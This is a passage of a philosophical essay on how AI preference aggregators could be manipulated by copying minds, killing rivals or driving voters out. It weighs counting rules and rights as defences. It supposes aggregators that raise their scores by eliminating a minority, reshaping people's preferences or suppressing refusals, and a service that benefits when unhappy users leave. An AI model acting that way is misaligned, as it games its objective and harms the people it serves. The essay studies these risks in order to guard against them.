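Shulman and Bostrom consider designed preferences because digital minds could soon outnumber humans. One way to protect humans would be to create a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold humans' rights and property. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer minds to consent to this arrangement, and compare it with genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. They don't settle the question but suggest two differences between the two cases.

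Digital minds may have no default objective. Programmers have to train a mind towards one objective or another, so it may be reasonable for them to choose the one with better consequences. An engineered child might have deeper dispositions that clash with the engineered preference, and might sacrifice too much out of guilt about disappointing their parents. Programmers might be able to avoid such inner conflict in a digital mind by making it more unified, or by adding the preference with such a "light touch" that it doesn't interfere with the mind's other business.

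The point about defaults applies only partly to human children. Parents who don't select their children's genes leave them to chance, which is a recognisable default, and even a clinic that has to choose one of five embryos can choose at random. Upbringing has no such default, since every child has to learn some language and some manners. Most people accept that parents will pass on their own values, but they also expect parents to leave room for disagreement.

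Even though programmers have to choose some preferences, not every basis for choosing them is acceptable. A court needs some way of picking jurors, but the prosecutor may not pick twelve people who have promised to convict. Programmers can therefore cite the lack of a default when accused of interfering with what would have happened naturally, but not when accused of choosing preferences to suit themselves.

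The point about inner conflict doesn't yet apply to children, because nobody can predict all the other effects of changing their genes. It would apply if engineers could remove every conflicting disposition, and the result might resemble the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a caste that the state breeds and conditions for menial work. Most people who object to this wouldn't be reassured by more thorough conditioning. Contrary desires can make people miserable, but they also give people a reason to reconsider. Bales thinks the servants' lack of contrary desires is part of what impairs their autonomy.

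Shaping preferences only lightly is easier to defend for both. An aggregator might create newcomers who respect the forty's claim to land and quiet but otherwise live as they please. Parents do something similar when they bring up a child to respect minorities, provided the child can question what they teach.

### What designed approval can show

Now suppose the aggregator creates newcomers who approve of how it shares out resources, and then cites their approval as evidence that the shares are fair. A government that taught children from infancy to love its leader could cite their devotion in the same way. Approval is evidence of fairness only if people would be less likely to give it to an unfair arrangement. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

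$$\frac{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{fair})}{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{unfair})}$$

Suppose people whose preferences nobody designed have a 90% chance of approving of a fair arrangement and a 30% chance of approving of an unfair one. If we start out thinking an arrangement is equally likely to be fair or unfair, one such person's approval raises the probability that it's fair to 75%, because approval is three times as likely when the arrangement is fair.

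Now suppose the aggregator designs newcomers to approve whatever happens, and the design works on 95% of them. The other 5% judge as undesigned people do. The chance that a newcomer approves is then 99.5% if the arrangement is fair and 96.5% if it isn't. The ratio is only 1.03, so one newcomer's approval raises the probability of fairness from 50% to about 51%, and wouldn't raise it at all if the design worked on everyone.

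Refusals would still be very informative. A newcomer has a 0.5% chance of refusing a fair arrangement and a 3.5% chance of refusing an unfair one, so a refusal is seven times as likely if the arrangement is unfair. The ratio is the same for undesigned people, who refuse 10% of fair arrangements and 70% of unfair ones. Among a thousand newcomers, we would expect about five refusals if the arrangement is fair and 35 if it isn't. These figures assume that the newcomers judge independently. A thousand copies of one mind would probably all give the same answer. The aggregator must also not treat refusals as manufacturing faults and correct them, as a system that seeks approval would have reason to do.

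Another test is whether newcomers would still approve of worse terms. If they would approve just as readily of half their present share, or of none, their approval reflects their design. If fewer would approve as the terms get worse, their approval is at least partly a response to the terms. However, the aggregator could design newcomers to accept what it planned to offer and nothing less. To prevent this, someone else would have to decide what the newcomers will want before anyone knew the offer.

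Newcomers' approval would also mean more if they first had time to change their minds. In earlier work, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed giving AI persons a long period of development, like a human childhood, to explore their values and perhaps reject the ones their makers preferred. This would be useful only if their design hadn't already determined which values they would end up with.

A right to leave, which Petersen insists on, has a similar problem. Bales's servants are free to leave but never do, so their staying shows little. It would show more if newcomers sometimes left, and were more likely to leave when treated badly.

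The aggregator could also consult people whose wants it didn't shape, such as the hundred alive today. They have their own interests, and the sixty might be glad to take the newcomers' share, but the aggregator didn't choose those interests to match its plan.

None of this rules out designing newcomers who support an arrangement. If most of them wanted to protect the forty, the protection would probably last longer. But its fairness would have to be judged on other grounds, such as the lives it let the newcomers lead and their power to renegotiate it. The newcomers also couldn't consent on behalf of the forty, who might lose their community whether or not the newcomers approved.

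Petersen is confident in the argument but admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is wrong with it. He points out that intelligent people once thought they had good reasons for slavery, and that anyone able to make willing servants would have a strong incentive to find the practice acceptable. He recommends a wide margin for error. The designers of an aggregator would have a similar incentive to accept the approval of people it had created, since that approval would be easy to obtain and would always favour what they had built.

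## Protecting the count against changes in the population

We learn little from the approval of people who were designed to approve, but an aggregator that decides by counting how many people approve would count them like anyone else. Someone who can change who exists, or what people want, can therefore win the count without tampering with any votes.

### A trillion copies of one man

Wei Dai (2010), in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, imagines a villain called Dr. Evil, who learns that a rival group will run CEV in a week's time. He can't build his own AI by then, but he can scan his brain and turn it into software. In the story, CEV gives every human equal weight, and he assumes that a scanned human, or upload, counts as human. He therefore plans to make a trillion copies of himself, which would leave about seven billion other people with

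$$\frac{7\times10^{9}}{10^{12}+7\times10^{9}}\approx 0.7\%$$

of the total weight.

Dr. Evil has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical copies of an upload compress to little more than the size of one. CEV might treat identical copies as a single person, so he gives each a slightly different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their data, so the compressed archive fits in his storage.

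Some replies to Wei Dai suggest that the trick would fail. One is that the copies would all want to rule, so their wishes would cancel out. But if Dr. Evil only wants the universe arranged to his taste, and doesn't need to rule it himself, the copies all agree. Another reply is that the copies haven't lived separate lives, so they should get no more weight than merely possible people. This seems right for files on a disk, but a richer Dr. Evil could run the copies for a while first.

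Giving weight to all possible humans wouldn't solve the problem either. Wei Dai points out that the designers would have to say which possible minds are human, perhaps by measuring how far each is from a typical human mind. If they choose the typical mind themselves, they largely decide the result. If they use the average of existing minds, a trillion copies of Dr. Evil would shift it.

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed that the AI commit itself to destroying the copies of anyone who copied themselves to gain weight in the count. Wei Dai asked whose values would recommend such a commitment, since Dr. Evil would already hold 99% of the weight. Alexander agreed that the AI might deter later attempts but would have no reason to undo Dr. Evil's. The designers therefore have to protect the count before the AI carries it out.

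Swinging the vote by copying people takes far fewer copies in a small population. When the hundred people alive today vote for successors like themselves, PHASE OUT beats KEEP by 60 votes to 40. If one KEEP voter makes 21 copies of themselves, KEEP wins by 61 to 60. A PHASE OUT voter can then make more, and the side that can make the most copies wins.

### Killing rivals and shaping births

Baum's 2024 paper for GCRI gives a more general account. It defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values so that the result suits whoever took the action. The taxonomy separates changes to the aggregator's design from changes to the society it serves, and sorts both by Baum's three design decisions:

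| Decision | Changing the design | Changing society |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Combination | Gerrymander | None |

Fertility policy also changes who has standing. Baum's examples are Israel's long effort to maintain a Jewish majority and the forced sterilisation of minorities in many countries. If AI systems have standing, someone could also change the count by mass-producing them. Along with killing and forced assimilation, these methods cover all four routes to elimination.

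Baum then imagines two countries. C1 invests in AI research and C2 in weapons. C1 finishes its AI first and gives standing to every living human, including the people of C2. C2 then kills everyone in C1, and the AI follows the values of the people who are left. C1's decision to include C2's people is part of what makes the attack worthwhile. If the AI had served only C1's citizens, C2 might still have attacked to stop the project, but it couldn't have won control of the AI by killing them.

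Some manipulations are good, as when teachers persuade people to take ethics more seriously, so designers need a way to tell good ones from bad. Asking whether a change makes the count more accurate isn't enough because, as Baum points out, killing people passes that test. If only living adults have standing, a count of the survivors can be perfectly accurate. To condemn the killing, we have to appeal to the law or to a moral theory that doesn't depend on the count.

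Past killings already affect any count of the living. Indigenous peoples were once the only inhabitants of the Americas and are now a small minority there. Baum thinks they might have been a large majority without genocide, though imported diseases make the number hard to estimate. They also tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other peoples do. An aggregator that counts everyone alive today therefore probably gives those values less weight than it would have without the genocide.

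### Driving opponents out

Politicians have also changed electorates by driving out voters who oppose them. Glaeser and Shleifer (2005) call this strategy *The Curley Effect*, after James Michael Curley, who was mayor of Boston four times between 1914 and 1950. Curley relied on poor Irish voters. He built playgrounds and bathhouses in their neighbourhoods, let the wealthier Protestant districts decay, and insulted their residents. When a British officer asked to recruit Bostonians for the First World War, Curley told him to "take every damn one of them".

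Suppose a mayor has 45 supporters and 55 opponents. If 15 opponents move to the suburbs, the mayor wins by 45 to 40 without persuading anyone. But a policy that drives people away usually costs money, and it may also lose the mayor votes.

Glaeser and Shleifer model this trade-off. The leader charges each opponent a tax $q$ and gives the proceeds to supporters, but only a fraction $\sigma$ of the money arrives. There are $\rho(q)$ opponents for each supporter, and this ratio falls as the tax rises. In the simplest version, a small tax increases the leader's expected share of the vote if

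$$\frac{-\rho'(0)\,v_0}{\rho(0)\,[1+\rho(0)]}>\frac{(1-\sigma)\,v_1'(0)}{2(1-p)}$$

where $v_0$ is how strongly voters favour a leader from their own group, $v_1'(0)$ is how strongly they respond to gaining or losing a little money, and $p$ is the chance that the challenger comes from the leader's own group. The left side is larger when people leave readily and vote along group lines. The right side is larger when redistribution wastes more money.

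In this model, the strategy is more attractive when the leader has a long career ahead and when people can leave easily. A long career gives the leader more elections in which to benefit, and easy departure means that a smaller tax drives out more opponents. Economists often expect the opposite, that leaders with long careers ahead will look after the economy and that people's freedom to leave will discourage bad policies. The leader's supporters can end up poorer, because their wages may depend on working with the people who left. Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, while the US population grew by 63.9%.

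Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that term limits and decisions by a wider electorate would weaken the effect. A term limit might also help with an aggregator, since a system that plans for centuries has time to benefit from a changed population. Even a simple AI service could have a version of Curley's incentive. If it scores itself by its current users' average satisfaction, its score rises when the users who are hardest to please leave.

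### When the aggregator gains from the change

Dr. Evil, C2 and Curley each want a particular result and change the population to get it. The AI service gains from changing the population even if it has no preferred result, because a different group of people gives it a higher score. Similarly, an aggregator that maximises the average welfare of living people can raise that average by killing the forty, even if nobody has interfered with it.

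The choice of defence depends on whether outsiders or the aggregator would change the population. Designers can deter outsiders by punishing them or cancelling what they gain, as long as somebody else enforces the rule. An aggregator that gains from the change would have to enforce the rule against itself, so the designers need to remove the gain from its score. One commenter on Wei Dai's story suggested running CEV in secret so that nobody would have time to make copies, though they would distrust any organisation that did this. Secrecy also wouldn't stop an aggregator that changes the population itself.

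An aggregator could also change the population slowly. A housing policy that slightly lowers the forty's birth rate for a century would be much harder to recognise as manipulation than a trillion new uploads in a week, which people would easily notice if they were allowed to look.

### How fast the numbers might change

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. They asked the experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050.

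They then asked participants to assume that the first of these minds would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimate was that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. On that estimate, their welfare capacity would overtake that of all humans between five and ten years after the first one appeared. A society that waited for the first digital mind before deciding how to count them would have very little time to decide.

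These figures measure how much digital minds could benefit or suffer, not how many there would be. But most participants doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much within ten years, so this growth would probably require very large numbers of digital minds. Participants also disagreed widely. The mean estimate of the time needed to match a trillion humans was almost 500 years, even excluding "never" answers. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

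Digital minds can affect a count only if they have standing. Participants expected public support for giving digital minds full civil rights to remain limited in the first decade, and they expected companies to create most of the early ones. If digital minds had standing, a few companies could decide the result of a count.

### What a different counting rule could block

The table shows whether seven possible rules would stop somebody from gaining weight in the count by each route to elimination.

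| Rule | Killing | Preventing births | Changing preferences | Outnumbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the roll | If the dead stay on it | Yes | If it also freezes preferences | Yes |
| Ignore deliberate changes in numbers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Restore weight lost to violence | While members survive | If forced, while members survive | No | No |
| Count near-identical minds once | Partly | Partly | No | By copying only |
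| Divide the creator's vote among copies | No | No | No | By copying only |
| Limit the power of illegal copies | No | No | No | By illegal copying only |
| License the creation of minds | No | No | No | If somebody enforces it |

A "yes" means only that the route no longer wins votes. The aggregator may still take it for another reason, such as saving resources. The last three rules deal only with outnumbering, and only a frozen roll can help against changed preferences.

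### Freezing the roll

A frozen roll is a strict version of the present rule, in which nobody can join later. The dead have to stay on the roll, or C2 still gains by killing everyone in C1. Suppose the roll is the hundred people in KEEP, and the aggregator kills the forty. The average falls from 9.2 to 6 if they stay on the roll with a welfare of 0, but rises to 10 if the aggregator removes them.

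The aggregator needs a reliable register of everyone alive on the cutoff date and, if it is to ignore later persuasion, a record of what they wanted then. The date should be in the past, because announcing a future one gives people time to change the population first. One commenter on Wei Dai's story suggested using the time when Yudkowsky introduced CEV, since nobody could have been trying to manipulate CEV before then.

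A commenter called Blueberry proposed a narrower first list, limited to adults who were conceived without technological help and perhaps born before 2005. Those people could then decide whether to add others. There is good reason to start cautiously, because anyone left out by mistake can join in a later round, while ten trillion copies admitted by mistake could outvote any attempt to remove them. But a birth cutoff in the past would keep out the copies without excluding people conceived by IVF. Another commenter, Nancy Lebovitz, worried that a rule excluding them would encourage prejudice.

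Another reply is that the choice of date needs justifying. Using the population of 2000 gives more weight to groups that grew during the previous century, and it isn't clear why that is fair. Europeans, for example, made up about a quarter of humanity in 1900 and about an eighth in 2000. Using 1900 instead favours groups that had grown before then, and every earlier date has the same problem, because any date accepts the effects of all the conquests and epidemics that came before it. This seems to defeat the claim that a frozen roll is a fair sample of humanity. It doesn't defeat the more modest claim that a past date removes the incentive to manipulate the population, since any past date does that.

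The effect on later generations is a more serious problem. Everyone on a roll drawn up in 2030 will probably be dead by 2160, so the people alive then would live under the preferences of the dead and have no say, even on questions that nobody on the roll had ever considered. A roll drawn up in 1800 would have included many people who accepted slavery.

Freezing the roll also does little for the forty's successors. The forty keep their votes, but the sixty still outvote them, and the forty's children can never vote. Reopening the roll every thirty years would let later generations vote, but it would also give the aggregator a reason to influence who is on the roll each time. Freezing the roll is therefore easier to defend for a single decision than for an aggregator that governs indefinitely.

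### Correcting for what people did to the numbers

The aggregator could ignore deliberate changes in population instead of fixing the list of people whose values count. Gunnar Zarncke suggested this in a comment to Wei Dai, and would treat cloning oneself, birth control and murder alike. Zarncke compared the rule to inheritance, where an heir who murders another heir usually forfeits their own share.

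Another commenter, Jiro, replied that nobody proposes counting a couple of million extra Carthaginians who would be alive if Rome hadn't destroyed Carthage. Zarncke then narrowed the rule to changes that people make to manipulate the count, and suggested that societies eventually treat old crimes as beyond correction. That avoids the problem of Carthage, but it lets a group keep what it gains by violence if it had some other motive or if enough time passes.

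Motives are also hard to establish. Glaeser and Shleifer describe Detroit under Coleman Young, its first black mayor. Between 1970 and 1990, the city's population fell from 1.51 million to 1.03 million, and its black share rose from 43.7% to 75.7%. Young's policies gave white residents reasons to leave, but so did the decline of the car industry, the growth of the suburbs and racist hostility to Young. Glaeser and Shleifer admit they can't be sure he meant to drive anyone out. To apply the rule, an aggregator would have to settle disputes like this one and then estimate what the population would otherwise have been.

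Copying can distort the count even when the motive is innocent. Another commenter imagines a scientist who copies himself trillions of times so that each copy can test a different hypothesis, and who plans to merge or discard the copies afterwards. If the AI ran CEV while he was working, he would dominate it as completely as Dr. Evil would. An aggregator that changes the population to raise its own score may also have no motive that fits the rule.

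A related proposal is to restore the weight that a group has lost to violence. If somebody kills twenty of the forty, each survivor could have two votes, which would keep the balance at 60 to 40. A similar correction could apply when births are forcibly prevented. However, if the killers leave no survivors, nobody can cast the extra votes. The aggregator could cast them on the victims' behalf, but it would have to guess what the dead, or the descendants they never had, would have wanted, and whoever made that guess would in effect control the votes.

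The correction could even encourage violence within a group. If 25 of the 40 members disagree with the other 15, killing the 15 would give the 25 all 40 votes. Denying killers the extra votes would prevent this, but the aggregator would have to identify them. For old crimes, it would also have to determine who belongs to the group now. These difficulties make exact compensation unrealistic, but some correction may still be right. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says that past generations should very plausibly get at least some consideration, since there is a case that people can benefit after death from having their wishes carried out.

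### Counting near-identical minds once

The most direct response to Dr. Evil is to give little extra weight to minds that are almost the same. This requires measuring how much minds differ. Blueberry considered counting hours of separate experience. If a person has lived for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, a copy that has spent one hour apart counts as 1/300,000 of a person. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would then count as about 3.3 million people. But he could match seven billion people by running each copy for about three months.

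A stricter version gives each further copy a tenth of the weight of the one before. The total is then

$$1+\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{100}+\cdots=\frac{10}{9}$$

so no number of copies could give him much more than one vote. Blueberry suggested applying this to minds with the same goals, whatever they have experienced.

Ordinary people also share goals, which is a problem for this idea. One commenter compared it to giving each political party one vote, so that a tiny party of cranks would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. Another, Phil Goetz, pointed out that weighting people by how much their minds differ could give insane people a lot of weight and people in homogeneous cultures very little. The basic precepts of Christianity might get only one person's weight. Identical twins might also lose part of their vote because they are alike.

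Giving one vote to each kind of preference could help the forty. The sixty and the forty would have one vote each, so killing some of the forty wouldn't reduce their group's weight. But killing 39 of them wouldn't reduce it either, so the count would give the aggregator no reason to keep more than one alive. A manipulator could also get around the rule by designing many minds that would vote the same way on one question but differ in almost everything else.

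### Rules for people who create minds

The remaining proposals depend on where a mind came from instead of what it is like. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would then have one vote between them, however different they became. *Ideas wanted*, a forum discussion of democracy among uploads, includes a proposal to treat children the same way, with parents giving up part of their vote to each child. Large families would then gain no advantage, but a group whose members had no children would still lose its votes as they died.

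Sharing votes requires a record of who made whom. It works less well for a newly designed mind, which has no original, especially if the creator is a company with no vote to share. If such minds get no votes, the aggregator can't win by creating them, but they may be people with as much at stake as anyone. The rule is also hard on copies, because a copy who has lived apart from their original for fifty years would still have a trillionth of a vote because of a decision they didn't make.

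*Ideas wanted* also suggests letting copies vote only after they have had time to become different, much as children wait until they are eighteen. This would stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves just before an election and merging again afterwards. But a reply in the discussion points out that designers could make copies that don't change.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can manufacture large numbers of loyal supporters for any cause, society will have to either give up equal votes for everyone or regulate who may create minds. They suggest that copies produced by illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a legal origin, which would reduce the incentive to make them. They hold that the two kinds of mind would have the same moral status, but think there could be overriding practical reasons for the law to treat them differently.

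Denying the vote to illegally made copies punishes them for someone else's crime. They also couldn't vote to end the restriction, and a majority could create a permanent underclass by making it illegal for a disfavoured group to copy themselves. The restriction would be difficult to enforce too. Two identical minds may both remember being the original, so officials would have to rely on registration.

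Licensing rules are meant to prevent the problem before anyone creates the minds. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans in a similar position. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, we would probably want some limit. Parents might have to deposit enough money to support each child, or apply for a permit under a quota. Either rule could apply to digital minds, and a quota would also limit the number of new voters.

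To enforce a quota, inspectors would have to know what is on every computer that could hold a mind. They couldn't infer the number of copies from the amount of hardware, since Dr. Evil fitted a trillion copies into space for a few hundred. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers, and suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and forgets everything else. Even so, a participant in *Ideas wanted* expects licensing to produce either a huge majority of unlicensed copies with no votes, or an illegal underworld that the government represses brutally. If unlicensed copies automatically gained full rights, the government would have a strong reason to keep their existence secret.

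Licensing could also be used to stop a disfavoured group from having children. A bond set at the cost of a child's needs would be four times as high for parents in the forty as for parents in the sixty, because the forty's wants take 40 units each to satisfy instead of 10. A quota could avoid this by reserving permits for each group in proportion to its present size. But if the aggregator issued the permits, it could refuse them to the forty whenever people like them lowered its score.

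## Limiting what the aggregator may do to groups

Better counting rules stop people from winning votes by changing the population, but the aggregator may still favor getting rid of a group for other reasons. Designers therefore also have to limit what it can do to groups, regardless of the count.

### Rights against killing and forced birth prevention

Under the simplest limit, the aggregator may not kill anyone, and it may not use force or threats to stop people from having children. It discards every option that breaks either rule and chooses among the rest as before.

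Designers would have to add the first prohibition themselves, since the count alone gives no grounds for condemning killing. As Baum's 2024 paper for GCRI points out, an aggregator in a democracy that has outlawed killing could treat the ban as society's own choice, but in an authoritarian country society hasn't made that choice collectively.

The prohibitions must also rule options out rather than lower their scores. If the forty are halfway through their lives, killing them and supporting people whose wants take few resources to satisfy raises total welfare by 640 points, or 16 per death. A penalty of 20 points per death would prevent that. But if the aggregator could use the 800 units this frees to support star-wishing minds, each with ten satisfied wishes, it would gain 7,840 points, or 196 per death. Any fixed penalty fails once satisfying the replacements takes few enough resources.

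An absolute limit on killing can't rule out every risk of death, because almost every large project carries some, and an aggregator that refused them all couldn't build a road. Designers would have to distinguish killing people from accepting a small chance that somebody dies, and the aggregator might exploit that distinction. The aggregator could also let the forty starve, unless they have a claim to support as well as a right not to be killed.

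The second prohibition rules out PHASE OUT if the aggregator would have to sterilise people or select their embryos against their will. It doesn't stop the aggregator from offering housing only to parents who choose children whose wants take few units to satisfy. A wider rule could require the same terms for all parents, but "the same terms" could mean equal units or equal satisfaction. These are very different offers, because satisfying eight wishes takes 8 units for one child and 40 for another.

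Unlimited reproductive rights would also let digital minds multiply until nobody else had any influence. Bostrom and Shulman think these rights need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities to reproduce, much as campaign finance laws restrict how billionaires can use their freedom of speech. That seems right, but the forty have reason to be nervous, because a majority that is allowed to adapt the right for people who reproduce unusually fast might also adapt it for people whose children are unusually expensive.

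### How many people must agree

Designers could also forbid the aggregator from acting unless a proportion $q$ of people agree. If $q$ is above 60%, the forty can block PHASE OUT, but the sixty can also block KEEP. The result then depends on what happens when neither option passes. If parents have the children they would have had anyway, the next generation may look much as it would under KEEP. If the aggregator falls back on the highest-scoring option, the threshold has no effect.

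A threshold protects only groups large enough to block a decision. At 99%, almost everyone can still agree to eliminate the remaining 1%, which is eighty million people in a world of eight billion. To give Iceland's roughly 400,000 people a veto, the threshold would have to be about 99.995%. Any other 400,000 people could then block a vaccine or demand something in return for allowing it, and under a unanimity rule a single person could do so.

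CEV requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which helps somewhat here. The forty could stop an active programme without everyone having a veto over everything. But the aggregator might classify a programme that stops the forty from having children as preventing something, so designers would also have to specify what counts as inaction. They also can't set the threshold for agreement by vote, because that vote would need its own threshold.

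A group can lose its veto by being outnumbered. If a proposal needs 80% approval, the forty can block it while they are 40% of the population. Once they live alongside 280 people with easily satisfied wants, they are 12.5% and no longer can. They could have voted against the expansion only if the aggregator had presented it as a decision about population rather than as a series of housing projects.

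### A say over preferences about oneself

People can protect themselves from their neighbours with a narrower power than a veto over things like vaccines. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes giving each person influence over which preferences about them an AI counts. Under one version of the rule, a preference about a man called Steve counts only if it expresses concern for his well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. Cederborg considers this kind of influence necessary, though far from sufficient, for an AI to be better than extinction from almost any individual's point of view.

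The rule would exclude a wish to see the forty dead or sterilised. It might not exclude a vote for PHASE OUT, because if the sixty just want the next generation to resemble themselves, their preference isn't about any living person. Designers could treat a preference about someone's future children as a preference about that person. Each group would then decide only about its own successors, so the result would be KEEP.

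The exception for well-being is large. The sixty could sincerely believe that the forty would be happier with wants that are easier to satisfy, since they would get ten wishes instead of eight. The rule would let the aggregator count that belief as a reason to persuade the forty. The rule also doesn't address people who want the forty's land and don't care what happens to them, or an aggregator that scores welfare directly without using anyone's preference as a reason.

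Cederborg returned to the problem in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). One commenter agreed that people should analyse such targets well before using them, but expected the first very capable AI systems to follow instructions instead of aiming at people's combined values. If so, a rule like Steve's would have to limit which instructions the system accepts, because the person giving them could otherwise ignore everyone else.

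Asking what Steve would approve of is also unsafe if the aggregator can change Steve first. For digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping an earlier saved state, which could observe the effects of a later change and veto it. If the forty were digital, their saved selves could reject persuasion that their later selves welcomed. But a conspiracy theorist's saved self could also veto a change that had freed him from his false beliefs, and biological people have no saved state. For humans, Bostrom and Shulman suggest guardian AIs that stand between people and highly persuasive systems, and early restrictions on using such systems.

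### A universe for each person

If the trouble comes from combining people's preferences, one response is to stop combining them. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person a simulated universe that continually adjusts to their values. People could be kings or adventurers, undo actions they regret, or share a universe with others and leave if it didn't work out. Yampolskiy argues that this would be better for everybody except people who want others to get less of what they want.

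This could help the forty a lot, because simulated land and quiet may take few resources. If simulating each five-unit wish took only one unit, the hundred people in KEEP could each have all ten wishes for a total of 1,000 units, the same as PHASE OUT. KEEP would then match PHASE OUT on every measure without replacing anyone. But some of the forty may want real land, or the company of particular people who have universes of their own.

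People would still have to divide resources among the universes, and their preferences about one another could affect the division. One way to limit this is to write a person's utility as $u_i(x_i,x_{-i},w)$, where $x_i$ is that person's own experience, $x_{-i}$ is everyone else's, and $w$ is the rest of the world. People first bargain using

$$\tilde u_i(x_i,w)=\max_{x'_{-i}}u_i(x_i,x'_{-i},w)$$

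which treats other people's lives as if they were already exactly as person $i$ would like. In this round, the sixty gain nothing by making the forty live differently. The outcome then becomes the fallback for a second round, in which people use their actual preferences. Two people could still agree, for example, that each will remove something the other finds repugnant.

The proposal is weakest on who may be created inside a universe. Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing. That would let an owner act cruelly without hurting anyone, but only if engineers could tell a zombie from a person, which nobody yet knows how to do. A rule against simulating existing people without their consent would protect the owner's enemies, but not new people whom the owner created to bully.

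Suppose everyone gets 22 units. Each of the sixty needs only 10 and could use the other 12 to run twelve digital minds, making 720 in all. Those minds would outnumber the original hundred if they have standing outside their owners' universes, and if they don't, each owner rules twelve people who have no protection. So a private universe with real inhabitants needs the same safeguards as the shared one. Yampolskiy also considers copying people at different ages and giving each copy its own universe, which would multiply the claims on resources.

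Giving people separate universes doesn't protect them from having their preferences changed. Yampolskiy assumes a well-aligned AI that won't tamper with its user to get better feedback. Without that assumption, a system meant to adjust a world to one person's values could change the person's values instead.

### Guaranteed shares

A less drastic approach leaves everyone in one world but reserves some of its resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider how to divide the future between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more welfare from each unit of resources than humans do. They compare giving everything to either side with giving 99.99% to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By the total rule, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because advanced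 technology could make even 0.01% an enormous fortune.

The argument depends on that fortune. In the worked example, 0.01% of 2,200 units is 0.22 units, which wouldn't satisfy a single wish. The aggregator would need 22 million units for the share to cover everything that KEEP uses. A percentage is therefore a poor guarantee until society is very rich, so designers might add an absolute minimum.

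It also matters who holds the share, because a reserve for humanity does not stop the sixty from taking all of it. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimums, listed from what they consider the strongest case to the weakest: everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life; everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, assuming no aliens have a claim to them; and existing humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, perhaps 10%. For eight billion people, the individual shares come to only 0.0008% of the total, so guaranteeing them requires far fewer resources than guaranteeing the collective share.

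A promise of equal shares for all would be much less secure, because new claimants could dilute the shares. If 2,100 digital minds joined the hundred people in KEEP, an equal split would give everyone one unit, enough for one cheap wish but no costly ones. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this kind of dilution could push a universal basic income below what humans need to survive. Dividing the money by benefit would be no better for humans, since money that would buy a human a day of life might go to a digital mind, for whom it would buy a year.

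Suppose the designers reserve 1,600 units for the forty and any successors with similar wants, and nobody else may use them. If the aggregator leaves the forty out, it can then support only sixty people whose wants take few units, which gives a total of 600 instead of KEEP's 920. Too few units remain for PHASE OUT or ENLARGE, so the total rule favours KEEP. The average rule still favours leaving the forty out, because the sixty alone average 10. The reserve therefore prevents the aggregator from raising the total by taking the forty's resources, but it can still raise the average by excluding them.

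Reserving those resources leaves less for people who could have used them better. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many of us already accept this for minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether privileging humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. A reserve based on existing claims or need is easier to defend than one based on whether a mind is biological or digital.

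Somebody also has to enforce the shares after their holders become weak. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to permanently uphold an agreement, such as a guarantee of minority rights. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, but the less skilled side might miss a hidden flaw. Alternatively, the less skilled side could build it, if it had the skill to make one good enough, and let the other side inspect it. Neither method is likely to work against a far more capable aggregator, so the forty would need their treaty bot before the aggregator became powerful.

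### Priority for groups

Designers could instead make the score itself value the survival of groups. Ordinary priority for the worst off doesn't do this, since leaving out the forty raises the lowest score. A priority rule for groups first adds up welfare within each group and then applies a function $g$ that grows more slowly as a group's welfare increases:

$$O=\sum_k g(W_k)$$

where $W_k$ is the total welfare of group $k$. With a square root for $g$, KEEP scores $\sqrt{600}+\sqrt{320}\approx42.4$ and PHASE OUT scores $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$. Unlike the rules in the earlier comparison of population axiologies, this one prefers KEEP to PHASE OUT.

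However, ENLARGE scores 46.9, so the larger population is still preferred. The best option lies between the two. With a square root, each group should get resources in proportion to how efficiently it turns them into welfare. A unit of resources satisfies one want for people with modest wants and a fifth of one for people with demanding wants, so the second group should get a sixth of the budget. That supports nine people with demanding wants and 184 with modest ones, and scores about 51.4.

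The rule therefore prevents the group from disappearing but might still favor shrinking it from forty to nine. If $g$ is a logarithm, which levels off faster, the best number is 27 or 28. The square-root formula gives humans about 0.1% of resources if digital minds are a thousand times as efficient, and about 0.01% if they are ten thousand times as efficient. A logarithm gives each side half. The designers' choice of curve affects the outcome more than almost anything else in the rule, and it is hard to see what would justify one curve over another.

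Group priority can also override individuals' needs. It could favour adding one moderately happy person to a tiny group of royals over doubling the welfare of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If each person counts as a separate group, the rule becomes ordinary priority for the worse off and no longer protects groups as such. If everyone belongs to one group, the forty have no separate claim and the rule again favours PHASE OUT.

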